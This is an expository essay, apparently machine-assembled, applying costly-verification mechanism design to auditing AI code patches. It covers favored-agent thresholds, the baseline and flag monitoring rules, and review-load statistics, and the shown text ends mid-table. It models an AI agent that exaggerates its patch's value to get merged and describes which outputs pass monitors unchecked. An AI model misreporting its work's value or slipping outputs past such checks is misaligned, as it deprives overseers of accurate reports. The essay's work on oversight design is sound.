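# Checking only claims that beat a default: what the costly-verification theorem says about auditing AI outputs

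## The problem: more AI output than anyone can check

In economics, costly verification is the problem of making a decision that depends on facts known to someone with a stake in the outcome. The decider can't rely on that person's word alone, and can find out the truth only by paying for an inspection. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives the example of a chief executive who is considering an investment. Her board members know things about it that she does not, but it would affect their divisions differently, so she can either take their word or hire consultants to check it. The European Commission faces a similar problem when two companies that want to merge tell it how efficient they will become.

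Research on costly verification goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 work, which allowed the parties to pay each other. A later branch excludes payments, so the decision-maker can only check, accept or refuse claims. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) solved a central case. Much simplified, its solution is to fix a default outcome, leave it unchecked, and inspect only a claim strong enough to displace it. Several rules for reviewing AI output look very similar, but the paper's proof applies to them only if the similarity is more than superficial.

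### One bug, two patches, one engineer

A software team has two patches for the same bug, one written by a strong coding model and the other by a weaker model whose habits the team knows from long use. Only one engineer can review patches, and there are many more bugs like this one than she has time for.

The engineer is the overseer (economists say "principal"), the party that decides what to accept and spends time on checks. The strong model is the agent, the informed party whose output she is judging. The agent's type is the true worth of its patch to the team, and its claim is what it reports that worth to be. Both are measured in hours of saved work. A check is a review that reveals the true worth. We assume for now that it always does, and that it takes two hours. The weaker model's patch is the default, the outcome that stands when no claim is strong enough to displace it. It saves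 three hours on average, and the engineer doesn't ask the weaker model for a claim.

Now suppose the strong model's patch is equally likely to be worth 8 hours, 4 hours or minus 6 hours (because it breaks something), and the model knows which. The theory doesn't require exact knowledge. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that an agent's type can instead be its best estimate given its information, provided the overseer has no private information of her own. They do assume that every agent wants the good, whatever its value to the overseer. Here, that means the model acts as if only getting its patch merged mattered.

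The table gives the hours saved per bug, after the cost of reviews, under four ways of running the team.

| Rule | Patch worth 8 | Patch worth 4 | Patch worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every claim | 8 | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Always use the default | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Review every strong patch, use the better one | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Review only claims of 8, otherwise use the default | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

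Believing every claim does worst, because a model that optimizes only for merging will report a value of 8 every time. Reviewing everything does no better than ignoring the strong model, because the reviews use up as much value as the good patches add. The selective rule does best because it skips reviewing the patch worth 4, which beats the default by too little to justify two hours of reading.

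The selective rule also gives the model no reason to exaggerate. Suppose its patch is worth minus 6. If the model reports that value, the default ships. If it claims 8, the engineer reviews the patch, finds the true value, and still ships the default. Economists call a rule incentive compatible when no agent gains by making a false claim under it. This rule involves hardly any punishment, since exaggerating leads to the same outcome as reporting honestly. It is incentive compatible largely because the default ships whenever nobody checks, whatever the model reported (the constant-outcome condition).

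All of this assumes that the engineer follows the rule she announced, which is harder than it sounds. If the rule works, every claim of 8 that she reviews is true, so each two-hour review looks wasted in hindsight. She will also sometimes hear a claim of 4, have every reason to believe it, and be tempted to merge that patch unread, since 4 is more than 3. Once she does that regularly, the patches worth minus 6 will arrive with claims of 4. Commitment means fixing the rule beforehand and following it anyway. Erlanson and Kleiner say the most important thing the overseer must commit to is the checking, because her checks never find a false claim.

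### How scarce the engineer is

If review took little time, the engineer could read everything and would have little use for the theory. The fullest measurement of the pressure on her is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one mid-sized business-software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year with the help of AI. The measure of output was the pull request, a bundle of code changes that a developer submits for merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

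Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The tools caused only part of this increase. The more cautious estimate of their effect, from comparing developers with colleagues in the same calendar month, is a factor of about 1.5. Reviewers have to handle the total whatever its cause. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

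Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, and the median reviewer commented on roughly three pull requests a month throughout, regardless of how many came in. Reviewers handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them without comment. Someone who does this may or may not have read the pull request carefully, and only a careful reading is a check in the sense of the patch example.

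The measures available to He and colleagues do not show that the code got worse. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they call essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones declined slightly. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems to be the most it can show. A merge rate means little once reviewers have stopped looking closely. The share of reversals shrinks if new work grows faster than reversals do, and neither measure captures defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also enthusiastic about AI and did not cap spending on it, so its figures are not an industry average.

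Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI research code from 224 organisations and counts how many pull requests got a formal review from a human other than the author. The rate stayed at about 80% for work without traces of AI. It was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for work with such traces, but the gap disappears when the count is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people account for it. Among those the paper labels "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so some of these people were already skipping review. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that, for a given author in a given month at their company, pull requests with the AI label were no less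 likely to get a human review than the others. Volume seems to reduce review more than any leniency towards AI code does. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open source, found that most pull requests produced by humans and AI together closed without any explicit review, and that those from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members.

The time a check takes is harder to estimate. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), which draws on a handful of interviews, one developer said that checking code took three to four times as long as the model took to generate it. Several other interviewees gave a reason to believe this estimate. They described generated code that looks right at first glance and is locally coherent but is hard to validate against the rest of the system, so a quick look does little to establish that it is correct.

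One recommendation from He and colleagues is that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. They are recommending a default and commitment, though they do not use these economists' terms.

### The baseline rule and the flag rule

Two ways of making that decision recur in work on AI oversight. Both are simple enough to state as procedures for the engineer.

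Under the baseline rule, the strong model and the weaker model each write a patch for the same bug. The weaker model's patch is the trusted baseline, an output the overseer is willing to use unchecked. A program or a person compares the two patches. If they do not differ in any way that matters, the team accepts the strong model's patch without review, since it would have accepted the same thing from the weaker model. If they do differ, the engineer reviews the strong model's patch, and the team uses it if it passes and the baseline if it fails. An existing procedure can serve as the baseline just as well as a second model. For example, a hospital could accept a model's dosing advice when it matches the standard table and call a pharmacist when it does not.

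Under the flag rule, only the strong model submits a patch, and the engineer doesn't compare it with anything. A monitor, which is a cheap automated reader, scores the patch for signs of trouble, such as a disabled test or a connection to an outside server that the bug fix doesn't need. If the score passes a cut-off, the engineer reviews the patch and merges it only if it passes her review. Otherwise, the patch goes in as the strong model wrote it. The company that He and colleagues studied had moved towards a similar rule by the end of the study, when it began to route pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

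Some protocols in AI control have one of these two forms. This field studies how to get useful work from a model that might be working against its users.

Like the selective rule in the table, both rules have the engineer check a minority of patches and let the rest through. But neither relies on the strong model's own report of what its patch is worth. The baseline rule triggers a check when the patch differs from the baseline, and the flag rule does so when the patch gets a suspicious score. In the economic rule, the trigger is the agent's claim to deserve better than the default. The baseline rule lets through unread only what the team would have accepted anyway, while the flag rule lets through anything the strong model produced that the monitor didn't flag.

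### What a guarantee could mean

The claim that an AI review rule "inherits the guarantee" of the economic theorem could mean any of three different things, which are easy to confuse.

It could mean that the agent has no reason to misreport, which is called incentive compatibility. The theorem guarantees a strong form of it. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that honesty remains a best reply for an agent even if it knows exactly what all the other agents have reported, so the result does not depend on what agents guess about each other.

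It could mean that no other rule does better on average once the effort of checking is counted. The theorem guarantees this too, but only among rules that use claims and checks without payments and that give agents no reason to lie. The average is also based on the overseer's beliefs about how good the patches are likely to be. If an engineer believes that one strong patch in three is harmful, when the true figure is two in three, the rule she chooses may not be the best one for her team.

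A guarantee could also mean that no bad output gets used unchecked. Most people probably understand the word this way when the subject is AI safety, but the theorem does not establish this. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that their best rule falls short of what a fully informed overseer would do. Under the rule, the overseer makes some checks that she would not have needed with full information. She also sometimes accepts the default when a rival was better, because the rival's advantage was too small to justify a check. In the case where she could keep the good herself, she may give it unchecked to an agent when keeping it would have been worth more to her. That cannot be true on average, or she would have chosen another default, but it can be true in a particular case.

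In the patch example, the default saves three hours on average. That could mean that four patches in five save four hours each and the fifth wastes one. Under the selective rule, the team merges the default patch unchecked for two bugs in three. So even when the rule works as designed, the team would merge a patch it would have been better off without for about 13 bugs in every 100.

The engineer could insist on reading every patch before it ships. The best way to do this is to review the strong patch when it claims 8 or 4, and otherwise to review the default and discard it if it is harmful. This gains her 6, 2 and 1.2 hours in the three cases, or about 3.1 on average, against 4 under the selective rule. She therefore gives up nearly an hour per bug to rule out unread harm. She may well think that worthwhile, and if a bad patch could lose the team a hundred hours rather than one, the figures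 and the best rule would both change. But the theorem maximises an average, in which the harm from a bad patch is weighed against reading time like any other loss.

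## The optimal rule: a default, a threshold and a check

In the patch example, only one agent made claims, and the default was a patch from a weaker model that made none. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove their theorem in a more general setting, where several agents compete for the same thing and any of them can be the default.

### The model

An overseer has one indivisible good to give away, and several agents want it. For example, a dean may have a job slot to give to one of several departments, or a government may be able to build a hospital in one of several towns. An agent's type, t, is what the overseer gains if that agent gets the good. She knows only its distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that t is at most x. The types are independent, so she learns nothing about one agent's type from another's. They are also all positive, so giving the good to anyone is better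 than wasting it.

The overseer can check an agent at a cost c, and the check reveals the agent's type exactly. Very small errors in the check change the best rule only slightly. The check costs the agent nothing and neither side can pay the other, so the worst that can happen to a liar is not getting the good. If the overseer could also impose a fine, she could check less often.

Each agent wants the good whatever its type, so its payoff is the probability of getting it. A lie can only change that probability, so an agent that is desperate for the good has the same reasons to lie as one that wants it only mildly.

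Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the overseer gains nothing from a procedure with several rounds of messages and checks that depend on what came before. She can do just as well by asking each agent for its type once, checking at most one agent, and giving that agent the good if its claim was true. A rule then consists of two probabilities for each agent, p and q, given everyone's claims. Here p is the probability that the agent gets the good, and q is the probability that it is checked and gets the good. The overseer wants to maximize the expected value of p·t − q·c, summed over all agents.

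### Three theorems

The paper's optimal rule is the favored-agent mechanism. The overseer chooses a favored agent and a threshold, v*, in advance. She then subtracts the cost of checking each claim from its value, so a claim of 0.5 with a checking cost of 0.1 counts as 0.4.

- If the net claims of all the other agents are below v*, the favored agent gets the good and nobody faces a check.
- If at least one of the other agents has a net claim above v*, the overseer checks whichever agent has the highest net claim, which may be the favored agent. That agent gets the good if its claim was true. If the claim was false, the good goes to someone else.

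The favored agent's own claim doesn't affect whether the overseer checks anyone. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest imagining that the overseer doesn't ask the favored agent for a claim until another agent has passed the threshold.

Theorem 1 shows that a rule is optimal if and only if it is the best favored-agent mechanism, or a lottery between several that tie for best. (Rules that differ only in events of probability zero count as the same.) Theorem 2 shows that each possible favored agent has exactly one best threshold, and the paper gives a formula for it. Theorem 3 shows that the overseer should favor the agent whose best threshold is highest. Exact ties are rare, so there is normally only one optimal rule.

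The "only if" in Theorem 1 means that an overseer who uses any other rule loses value on average, provided the model's assumptions hold for her.

### From checking everything to checking 60% of the time

Suppose there are two agents, each with a type equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each check reduces the overseer's payoff by 0.08. An overseer who knew both types would give the good to the agent with the higher type, and her average payoff would be 0.667. If she never checks, both agents will claim a type of 1, so she has to pick blindly and her average payoff is 0.5.

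Ben-Porath and colleagues motivate their rule by improving an obvious one step by step. The obvious rule is to check the highest claim every time and give the good to that agent if the claim is true. No agent can gain by lying, and the better agent always gets the good. The overseer earns 0.667 minus the 0.08 cost of a check, or 0.587.

This wastes money when the highest claim is below 0.08, because the check then costs more than the good could be worth. So the overseer stops checking in those cases and gives the good to no one. Agents still have no reason to lie, since an exaggerated claim either loses to a higher one or leads to a check. But the good is now sometimes wasted, even though giving it to any agent would be worth something. Giving it to an agent chosen at random would be better, and wouldn't tempt anyone to lie either.

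Instead of drawing lots, the overseer announces in advance that agent 1 will get the good whenever both claims are below 0.08. Suppose agent 2's claim is below 0.08 and agent 1's is above it. Under the rule so far, the overseer checks agent 1 and then gives it the good. But agent 1 would also have got the good, without a check, if it had claimed less than 0.08. Since agent 1 gets the good whatever it claims, it has no reason to lie, and the overseer can skip the check.

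She now has a favored-agent mechanism with agent 1 as the favored agent and a threshold of zero. She only has to choose a better threshold. Raising it saves checks, but agent 2 then loses more often when it is the better choice. The best value is 0.32.

| Rule | How often she checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 0.5000 |
| Always check the highest claim | 100% | 0.5867 |
| The same, but if both claims are below 0.08, no check and nobody gets the good | 99.4% | 0.5868 |
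| The same, but in those cases an agent drawn at random gets the good | 99.4% | 0.5871 |
| Favor agent 1, threshold 0 | 92% | 0.5930 |
| Favor agent 1, threshold 0.32 | 60% | 0.6080 |
| Know both types for free | 0% | 0.6667 |

Skipping claims too low to ever be worth checking adds almost nothing here, because such claims are so rare. Nearly all of the improvement comes from naming a recipient in advance and making it fairly hard for anyone else to displace that recipient.

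The best rule still earns about 0.059 less than full information would. Most of the shortfall, 0.048, is the cost of the checks. The other 0.011 comes from the 8% of cases in which agent 2 is better than agent 1 but not good enough to pass the threshold. Ben-Porath and colleagues mention another loss that can't occur in this example. If some agents cost more to check than others, a slightly worse agent can win because its claim is cheaper to verify.

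These steps explain why the rule is good, but they don't rule out a better rule of a quite different form. Ben-Porath and colleagues call the intuition "very incomplete" for this reason, and the full proof of Theorem 1 is much longer.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the highest net claim among the agents who are not favored is v. The overseer can give the good to the favored agent unchecked, which earns her that agent's average type, E(t). Or she can ask the favored agent for a claim too, check whoever has the highest net claim, and give that agent the good. She then earns the larger of v and the favored agent's type minus the cost of a check, so her expected payoff is E max(t − c, v).

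Checking becomes more attractive as v rises. The threshold v* is the point at which the two options are worth the same:

E(t) = E max(t − c, v*)

It is convenient to add the cost of the check back on and write t* = v* + c. If all agents cost the same to check, t* is the lowest type that can displace the favored agent. The condition becomes

E(t) = E max(t, t*) − c

The difference between max(t, t*) and t is the amount by which t falls short of t*, or zero if t is above t*. So the equation requires the average shortfall of the favored agent's type below t* to equal the cost of a check. The average shortfall is also the area under the distribution function up to t*, which gives an equivalent formula that is easier to work with:

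∫ F(x) dx, from the lowest possible type up to t*, = c

For a type spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(x) = x, and the area under F up to t* is t*²/2. Setting this equal to 0.08 gives t* = 0.40 and a threshold of 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32. Agent 2's type is above 0.40 in 60% of cases, so the overseer checks 60% of the time.

The proof of Theorem 2 compares this threshold with any other. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.32. The two rules differ only when agent 2's net claim is between those values. If it is 0.4, for example, the overseer gives the good to agent 1 unchecked under the higher threshold and earns 0.5 on average. Under the lower threshold, she would ask for both claims, check the higher claim and earn 0.535 on average. A threshold that is too low also reduces her average earnings, because she checks when the default would be better. If agent 2's net claim is 0.2,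 she earns 0.459 on average by checking, but would earn 0.5 by giving the good to agent 1 unchecked.

The formula depends only on the favored agent's types below t*, because checking that agent is useful only if the check can reveal that the agent is bad. If the overseer learned that the agent's best work was far better than she had thought, with every type above 0.40 now worth twice as much, the threshold would stay at 0.32. When the favored agent has a high type, it gets the good whether or not she checks, so the improvement raises the value of checking and of not checking by the same amount.

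Ben-Porath and colleagues contrast this with Martin Weitzman's 1979 formula for search. Weitzman's searcher, say a person looking for a flat, pays to inspect options one after another and has to inspect an option before taking it. His formula is almost the same but has t* on the left-hand side instead of E(t). This reverses the role of inspection, because the searcher already has something in hand and benefits from an inspection only if it turns up something better. With the same numbers as above, the searcher should keep inspecting options of this kind until the best one found is worth at least 0.60. This threshold depends only on the upper end of the distribution, whereas the overseer's threshold of 0.40 depends only on the lower end, because the overseer can take the favored agent unseen.

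### The core of the proof

The proof of Theorem 1 rests on a simple observation about lies. For an agent that doesn't know the others' types, let P(t) be its overall chance of getting the good if it claims type t, and let Q(t) be its chance of being checked and then getting the good. P and Q are the averages of p and q over the other agents' possible types.

Suppose the agent's true type is s and it falsely claims t. A check would expose the lie, and the agent would get nothing. So it gets the good only if the overseer accepts the claim without checking, which happens with probability P(t) − Q(t). This probability doesn't depend on s, so every agent that falsely claims t gets the same payoff, whether its true type is nearly as good as claimed or close to worthless.

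In most models of this kind a lie is worth more to some types than to others, and the analysis has to keep track of which types want to imitate which. Here it doesn't. Honesty requires P(s) to be at least P(t) − Q(t) for every true type s and every false claim t. Since the right-hand side is the same for all s, the overseer only needs to worry about the type with the smallest chance of getting the good by being honest. If this worst-off type has no reason to lie, nobody has. Writing φ for its chance, the requirement becomes

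Q(t) ≥ P(t) − φ

Checks use resources, so under an optimal rule the overseer makes no more than she needs, and the two sides of the condition are equal. The chance of acceptance after a check must then equal the total chance of acceptance minus the worst-off type's chance. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) states the same condition as a lower bound on how often she must check each claim.

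In the two-agent example, agent 1 is favored. If its type is below 0.4, it gets the good exactly when agent 2's type is also below 0.4, so its worst-off types get the good with probability 0.4. If its type is 0.7, it gets the good whenever agent 2's type is below 0.7, so its chance is 0.7. By the formula, the overseer must check this claim with probability 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and she does, because she checks agent 1 when agent 2's type is between 0.4 and 0.7. Agent 2 is not favored and its worst-off types never get the good, so its φ is zero and the overseer has to check every claim she accepts from it.

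Now we can substitute the formula for Q into the overseer's payoff. It becomes the sum over all agents of

E[P(t)(t − c)] + φc

The first part is what she would earn if she checked every recipient, and the second is what she saves by skipping some of those checks. Raising φ for one agent by 0.1 saves her a tenth of a check on that agent, but she must then give the good to that agent at least that often even when its type is very low. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this the key trade-off in the model.

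The rest of the proof finds the best compromise in two stages. The first stage fixes each agent's φ and finds the best way to allocate the good while honoring these minimum chances. The optimal allocation uses the same threshold for all agents. Above it, the agent with the highest net type gets the good. Below it, each agent gets only its guaranteed minimum. The original argument takes several steps. Erlanson and Kleiner's shorter proof uses the fact that a "greedy" procedure can solve the problem. The overseer gives the highest net type as large a chance as she can, then does the same for the next highest, and so on, until she needs everything that is left to honor the guarantees.

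In the second stage, the threshold is fixed and the overseer chooses the guarantees. Her payoff is linear in them, so one of the extreme combinations is optimal. In all but one of these, a single agent, called the favored agent, has the largest guarantee the threshold allows and the others have none. The other combination gives no agent a guarantee, so nobody gets the good when all claims are low. The overseer can ignore it as long as every type is worth something, because withholding the good is then wasteful.

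The proof only requires that honesty be in an agent's interest on average, but under the best rule it is in the agent's interest even if the agent knows the others' claims. For some ways of allocating the good, this stronger guarantee requires additional checks. But Erlanson and Kleiner prove that the overseer can always rearrange such a rule so that honesty is in every agent's interest whatever the others have said, while every type of every agent keeps the same chance of success and the expected cost of checking doesn't change. They note that this equivalence fails if checks are imperfect.

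### When the overseer can keep the good

So far the overseer has had to give the good to one of the agents or waste it. In the patch example, she could also use the weaker model's patch. Suppose she has a fallback that she knows is worth R. Ben-Porath and colleagues treat it as one more agent, whose type is certain to be R and which costs nothing to check. Its threshold is R. If R is higher than every real agent's threshold, the fallback is favored. She uses it unless an agent's net claim is above R, in which case she checks the highest net claim. If R is lower than at least one real agent's threshold, she ignores the fallback and uses the same rule as before.

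The case of a single agent is the closest to the review of AI outputs. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, write it out separately. With an agent of the kind we have been using (types spread evenly between 0 and 1, a check that costs 0.08), the threshold for the agent is 0.32, and the rule is:

- If R is below 0.32, accept the agent without a check, whatever it says.
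- If R is above 0.32, keep the fallback unless the agent claims more than R + 0.08. Check any such claim and accept the agent if it is true.

The table compares the rules for several values of the fallback. The last column gives the share of cases in which the agent's claim would be high enough to trigger a check under the selective rule.

| Worth of fallback | Accept the agent unchecked | Always keep the fallback | Check claims above R + 0.08, else keep the fallback | Share checked |
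|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0.500** | 0.200 | 0.459 | 72% |
| 0.32 | **0.500** | 0.320 | **0.500** | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.588** | 42% |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.800 | **0.807** | 12% |

For R = 0.5, the overseer keeps the fallback in 58% of cases, which contributes 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29. In the other 42%, the agent's type is between 0.58 and 1 and averages 0.79. Subtracting the checking cost of 0.08 leaves 0.71, which contributes 0.42 × 0.71 = 0.298, so the total is 0.588. For R = 0.2, under the selective rule she would check 72% of claims to avoid agents worth less than 0.2. There are too few of these agents to justify the cost, so she does better to accept everything.

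When the fallback is favored, the overseer has checked every claim she accepts. Below the threshold the agent gets nothing, so its worst-off type has no chance of success and φ is zero. The formula for the number of checks then makes Q(t) equal to P(t). Her only remaining unchecked risk comes from the fallback itself, as it did with the weaker model's patch.

When the agent is favored, the overseer accepts it without checking, even when it is worth less than the fallback. With a fallback worth 0.2, that happens one time in five. This rule is still optimal, and agents still have no reason to lie, but only because she ignores what they say.

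The switch between the two regimes is abrupt. An overseer who values her fallback at 0.31 checks nothing, and one who values it at 0.33 checks 59% of claims. Their average payoffs are almost identical, because the two rules pay about the same near 0.32, but their risks of accepting something bad from the agent are very different. Someone who cares about that risk for its own sake would have an additional reason to prefer checking, which the overseer's average payoff doesn't include.

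The same formulas give the selective rule in the patch example, where a review took two hours. One in three of the strong model's patches is worth minus 6 hours, and none of the others is worth less than zero. The average shortfall below zero is therefore two hours, which equals the review time, so t* is zero and the strong model's threshold is 0 − 2 = −2 hours. The weaker model's patch is worth three hours on average, which is above that threshold, so it should be the default. The engineer should then review only claims above 3 + 2 = 5 hours, which here means only the claim of 8. She should merge the strong model's patches unread only if the alternative would set the team back more than two hours per bug. If the alternative were to leave the bug alone, at a value of zero, reviewing would still be worth her time.

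A good fallback works the same way with more than one agent. Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents of the kind above and a fallback worth 0.4. The overseer keeps the fallback if both types are below 0.48, which happens 23% of the time. In the other 77% of cases, she checks the higher claim and accepts it.

### When the overseer doesn't know the odds

To calculate the threshold, the overseer needs to know how likely each type is. An engineer who has worked with a model for a year may have a fair idea of this, but with a new model she probably doesn't. Some economists have therefore looked for robust rules. They assume the overseer knows only a few facts about the distribution, and seek the rule with the best average payoff under the least favorable distribution that fits those facts.

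Chen and colleagues suppose that she knows only the agent's average type. With one agent and a fallback, the robust rule has the same form as before, but she now switches regimes where R equals the average type. If the average is at least R, she accepts the agent unchecked. If it is lower, she checks any claim whose net value is at least R and otherwise keeps the fallback. The least favorable case is an agent whose type always equals the average, because checking such an agent never reveals anything useful.

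For an agent whose average is known to be 0.5, this moves the switch from 0.32 to 0.5. If the fallback is worth 0.45 and the types are actually spread evenly, the overseer following the robust rule accepts everything and earns 0.5, when selective checking would have earned her 0.56. Not knowing the distribution thus leads her to check less, though people may expect a "robust" rule to make her check more. The rule protects her average payoff from the possibility that checks are a waste of money, but it doesn't protect her from an individual bad outcome.

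Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study several agents under three degrees of ignorance about how their types are distributed. In each case they find a favored-agent mechanism that is robustly optimal, and no other rule does at least as well under every possible distribution and better under at least one. The table applies their thresholds to our two agents and gives the payoff if the types are in fact independent and evenly spread.

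| What the overseer knows | Threshold | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The exact distribution | 0.32 | 0.608 |
| Only that types lie between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.593 |
| Also that each type averages 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Also that the types are independent | 0.5 | 0.601 |

Surprisingly, the overseer who knows the average does worse here than the one who knows only the range. If types could be anything down to zero, the overseer who knows only the range can't guarantee herself any value, so checking puts no guarantee at risk. The overseer who knows that agent 1 is worth 0.5 on average can guarantee herself 0.5 by always choosing it unchecked, so if types might be correlated, any check could make her worse off.

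Bayrak and colleagues construct an example of how this can happen. In one version, agent 1 is worth either 6 or 2, agent 2 is worth either 7 or 0, both are high or low together with equal odds, and a check costs 2. Always choosing agent 1 earns 4 on average. With a threshold of 2, the overseer checks agent 2's claim of 7 whenever both are high, and ends up with 5 when she could have had 6 by choosing agent 1 without a check. Her average falls to 3.5. Once she can rule out such correlations, she can safely use a lower threshold again.

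So the rule keeps its form when the overseer doesn't know the distribution. It still has a default, a threshold and a check on the highest net claim above the threshold, and reporting honestly is still the best strategy. But the level of the threshold changes. In these robust versions it no longer depends on the cost of a check, although the overseer still subtracts that cost from each claim. The "only if" part of Theorem 1 no longer holds either. Bayrak and colleagues show that some robustly optimal rules are neither favored-agent mechanisms nor lotteries between them.

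Another way to avoid the problem is to look for a rule that is best for every distribution. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider agents who report their own score on a task, such as an exam taken at home. They find a truthful rule that is the best in its class for any distribution of types, provided the checks are accurate.

All of these versions assign a cost to each check. An engineer with many bugs may instead be limited to a fixed number of reviews. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies an overseer who has several identical goods to give away and can make fewer checks than she has goods. The best rule has two cutoffs. An agent receives a good if its type is above the higher cutoff and it ranks high enough for one of the goods, or if its type is above the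 lower cutoff and it ranks high enough for one of the checks. A lottery distributes any remaining goods.

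## Why the unchecked default does not reward lying

In the two-agent example, the overseer checks nobody in 40% of cases. She would never find out if an agent lied in those cases, but it has no reason to, because what an agent gets when nobody checks does not depend on what it says. This constant-outcome condition is also central to a much older model of lending, where it helps explain why so many loans have a fixed repayment.

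### A loan with a fixed repayment

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tried to explain why payments under many contracts don't depend on facts that ought to matter. A bond pays the same whether the firm has a good year or a very good one, and an insurance policy with a deductible pays nothing for small losses. If both parties could see what had happened, they would usually do better to share good and bad luck in more detail. Townsend's explanation is that only one party sees what happened, and proving it to the other costs money.

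Suppose a lender puts 30 into a project that is equally likely to return any amount between 0 and 100. Only the borrower sees the return. The lender can pay 5 to send an inspector, who always finds the true figure.

The lender could ask for a share of the return, but without inspections the borrower would report that the project had returned nothing. A contract with only two payments fails for the same reason. Suppose the borrower owes 40 after a return between 40 and 80, and 60 after anything higher, with no inspection in either case. A borrower with a return of 90 will pay 40, and the lender can't tell him apart from a borrower with a return of 50. Townsend assumes that people will always pay the smallest sum they can without being caught. Both sides can foresee this, so a contract with several uninspected payments amounts to a contract with only the lowest of them.

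Townsend proves that the borrower has no reason to misreport exactly when the contract meets two requirements. The borrower must owe the same sum whenever there is no inspection. Whenever there is one, his payment plus the cost of the inspection, which Townsend charges to the borrower, must total less than that sum. The second requirement matters because the borrower triggers the inspection himself by saying that he can't pay. If this cost him more than the fixed sum, he would pay the sum and say nothing.

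Suppose a borrower owes 40 on an ordinary debt. If he pays it, the lender does not inspect his project. If he pays less, she sends an inspector and takes whatever the project returned, up to 40. A borrower whose project returned 90 gains nothing by claiming he can't pay, because the inspector finds the 90 and he has to pay the 40 anyway. A borrower who pays in full has no reason to lie about his return either, "because the report is irrelevant", as Villamil (2005) writes in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*.

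On average, this lender receives 32 and spends 2 on inspections, so she just gets her 30 back. She could also get it back by taking 70% of the return, but then she would have to inspect every time, at a cost of 5. The borrower would keep 15 on average, compared with 18 under the debt.

Villamil sketches why debt needs the fewest inspections. Suppose another contract gives the lender the same income but lets the borrower keep something in some of the cases the lender inspects. The lender then has to make up for this with a higher fixed repayment. More borrowers will fail to meet it, so the lender has to inspect more often. Gale and Hellwig also found, in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (1985), that the standard debt contract was the best one that kept the borrower honest. These results hold as long as the decision to inspect doesn't involve chance.

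Insurance works the same way. A customer who files no claim pays the premium and receives nothing, no matter what small losses he says he has had. The insurer investigates only when he files a claim.

The lender investigates bad news and the overseer in the favored-agent mechanism investigates good news, but both investigate the news that would get the agent something better than it gets without a check. In the lending model, the default is the fixed repayment, and a borrower who wants to pay less has to make a claim that the lender will check.

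Townsend also extends the condition to two parties who each know something the other doesn't. If neither is inspected, the payment between them is constant. If only the first party is inspected, the payment can depend on what the inspection finds, but not on anything the second party says about itself. In general, what a party gets can depend on facts a check has established, but not on its own unchecked claims.

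### The favored agent

Like a borrower who pays in full, the favored agent can't gain by lying. If every other agent's claim is below the threshold, the favored agent gets the good whatever it says. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the other agents can't gain by lying either, because they can get the good only after a check.

As with the patches worth 4 hours, the overseer has to leave some believable claims alone for this to work.

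A lender who doesn't inspect still knows what she has received, because she gets 40 whatever the project returned. But an overseer who accepts the favored agent without a check may have received something worth 0.95 or something worth 0.05. The constant-outcome condition removes the reward for lying by making the outcome constant for the agent, but the outcome can still vary for the overseer.

### Votes and specific claims

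In both of these models, when the overseer gives something to one party, she doesn't give it to another. Erlanson and Kleiner instead study decisions that affect everyone at once, such as the chief executive's investment. The overseer chooses between a new policy and the status quo. Each agent's type is the amount, possibly negative, that the new policy's effect on that agent would add to the overseer's payoff. She wants to adopt the policy if the types add up to more than zero. As before, a check reveals an agent's type exactly, and nobody can pay anybody else.

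Suppose the executive must consider the investment's effects on two divisions, sales and production. Each effect could be anything from a loss of 10 million to a gain of 10 million, with every amount equally likely. The head of each division knows the effect on that division and wants the investment if the effect is positive. Checking the figures costs 0.8 million for sales and 0.2 million for production.

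Under the best rule, each head can just vote. A vote alone has a fixed baseline weight of 3.2 million for sales and 1.8 million for production. A head with a strong case can instead claim a specific figure. The executive then counts that figure minus the cost of checking it, because she must pay for the check whenever the claim matters. She invests if the total weight in favor is larger than the total weight against.

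She checks a claim exactly when it is decisive, meaning that the head gets their preferred decision and would not have got it with a bare vote. The table shows the case where sales would gain and production would lose.

| Effect on sales | Effect on production | Sum of weights | Decision | Claim she checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 | Invest | None |
| +9 | −1 | 8.2 − 1.8 = 6.4 | Invest | None |
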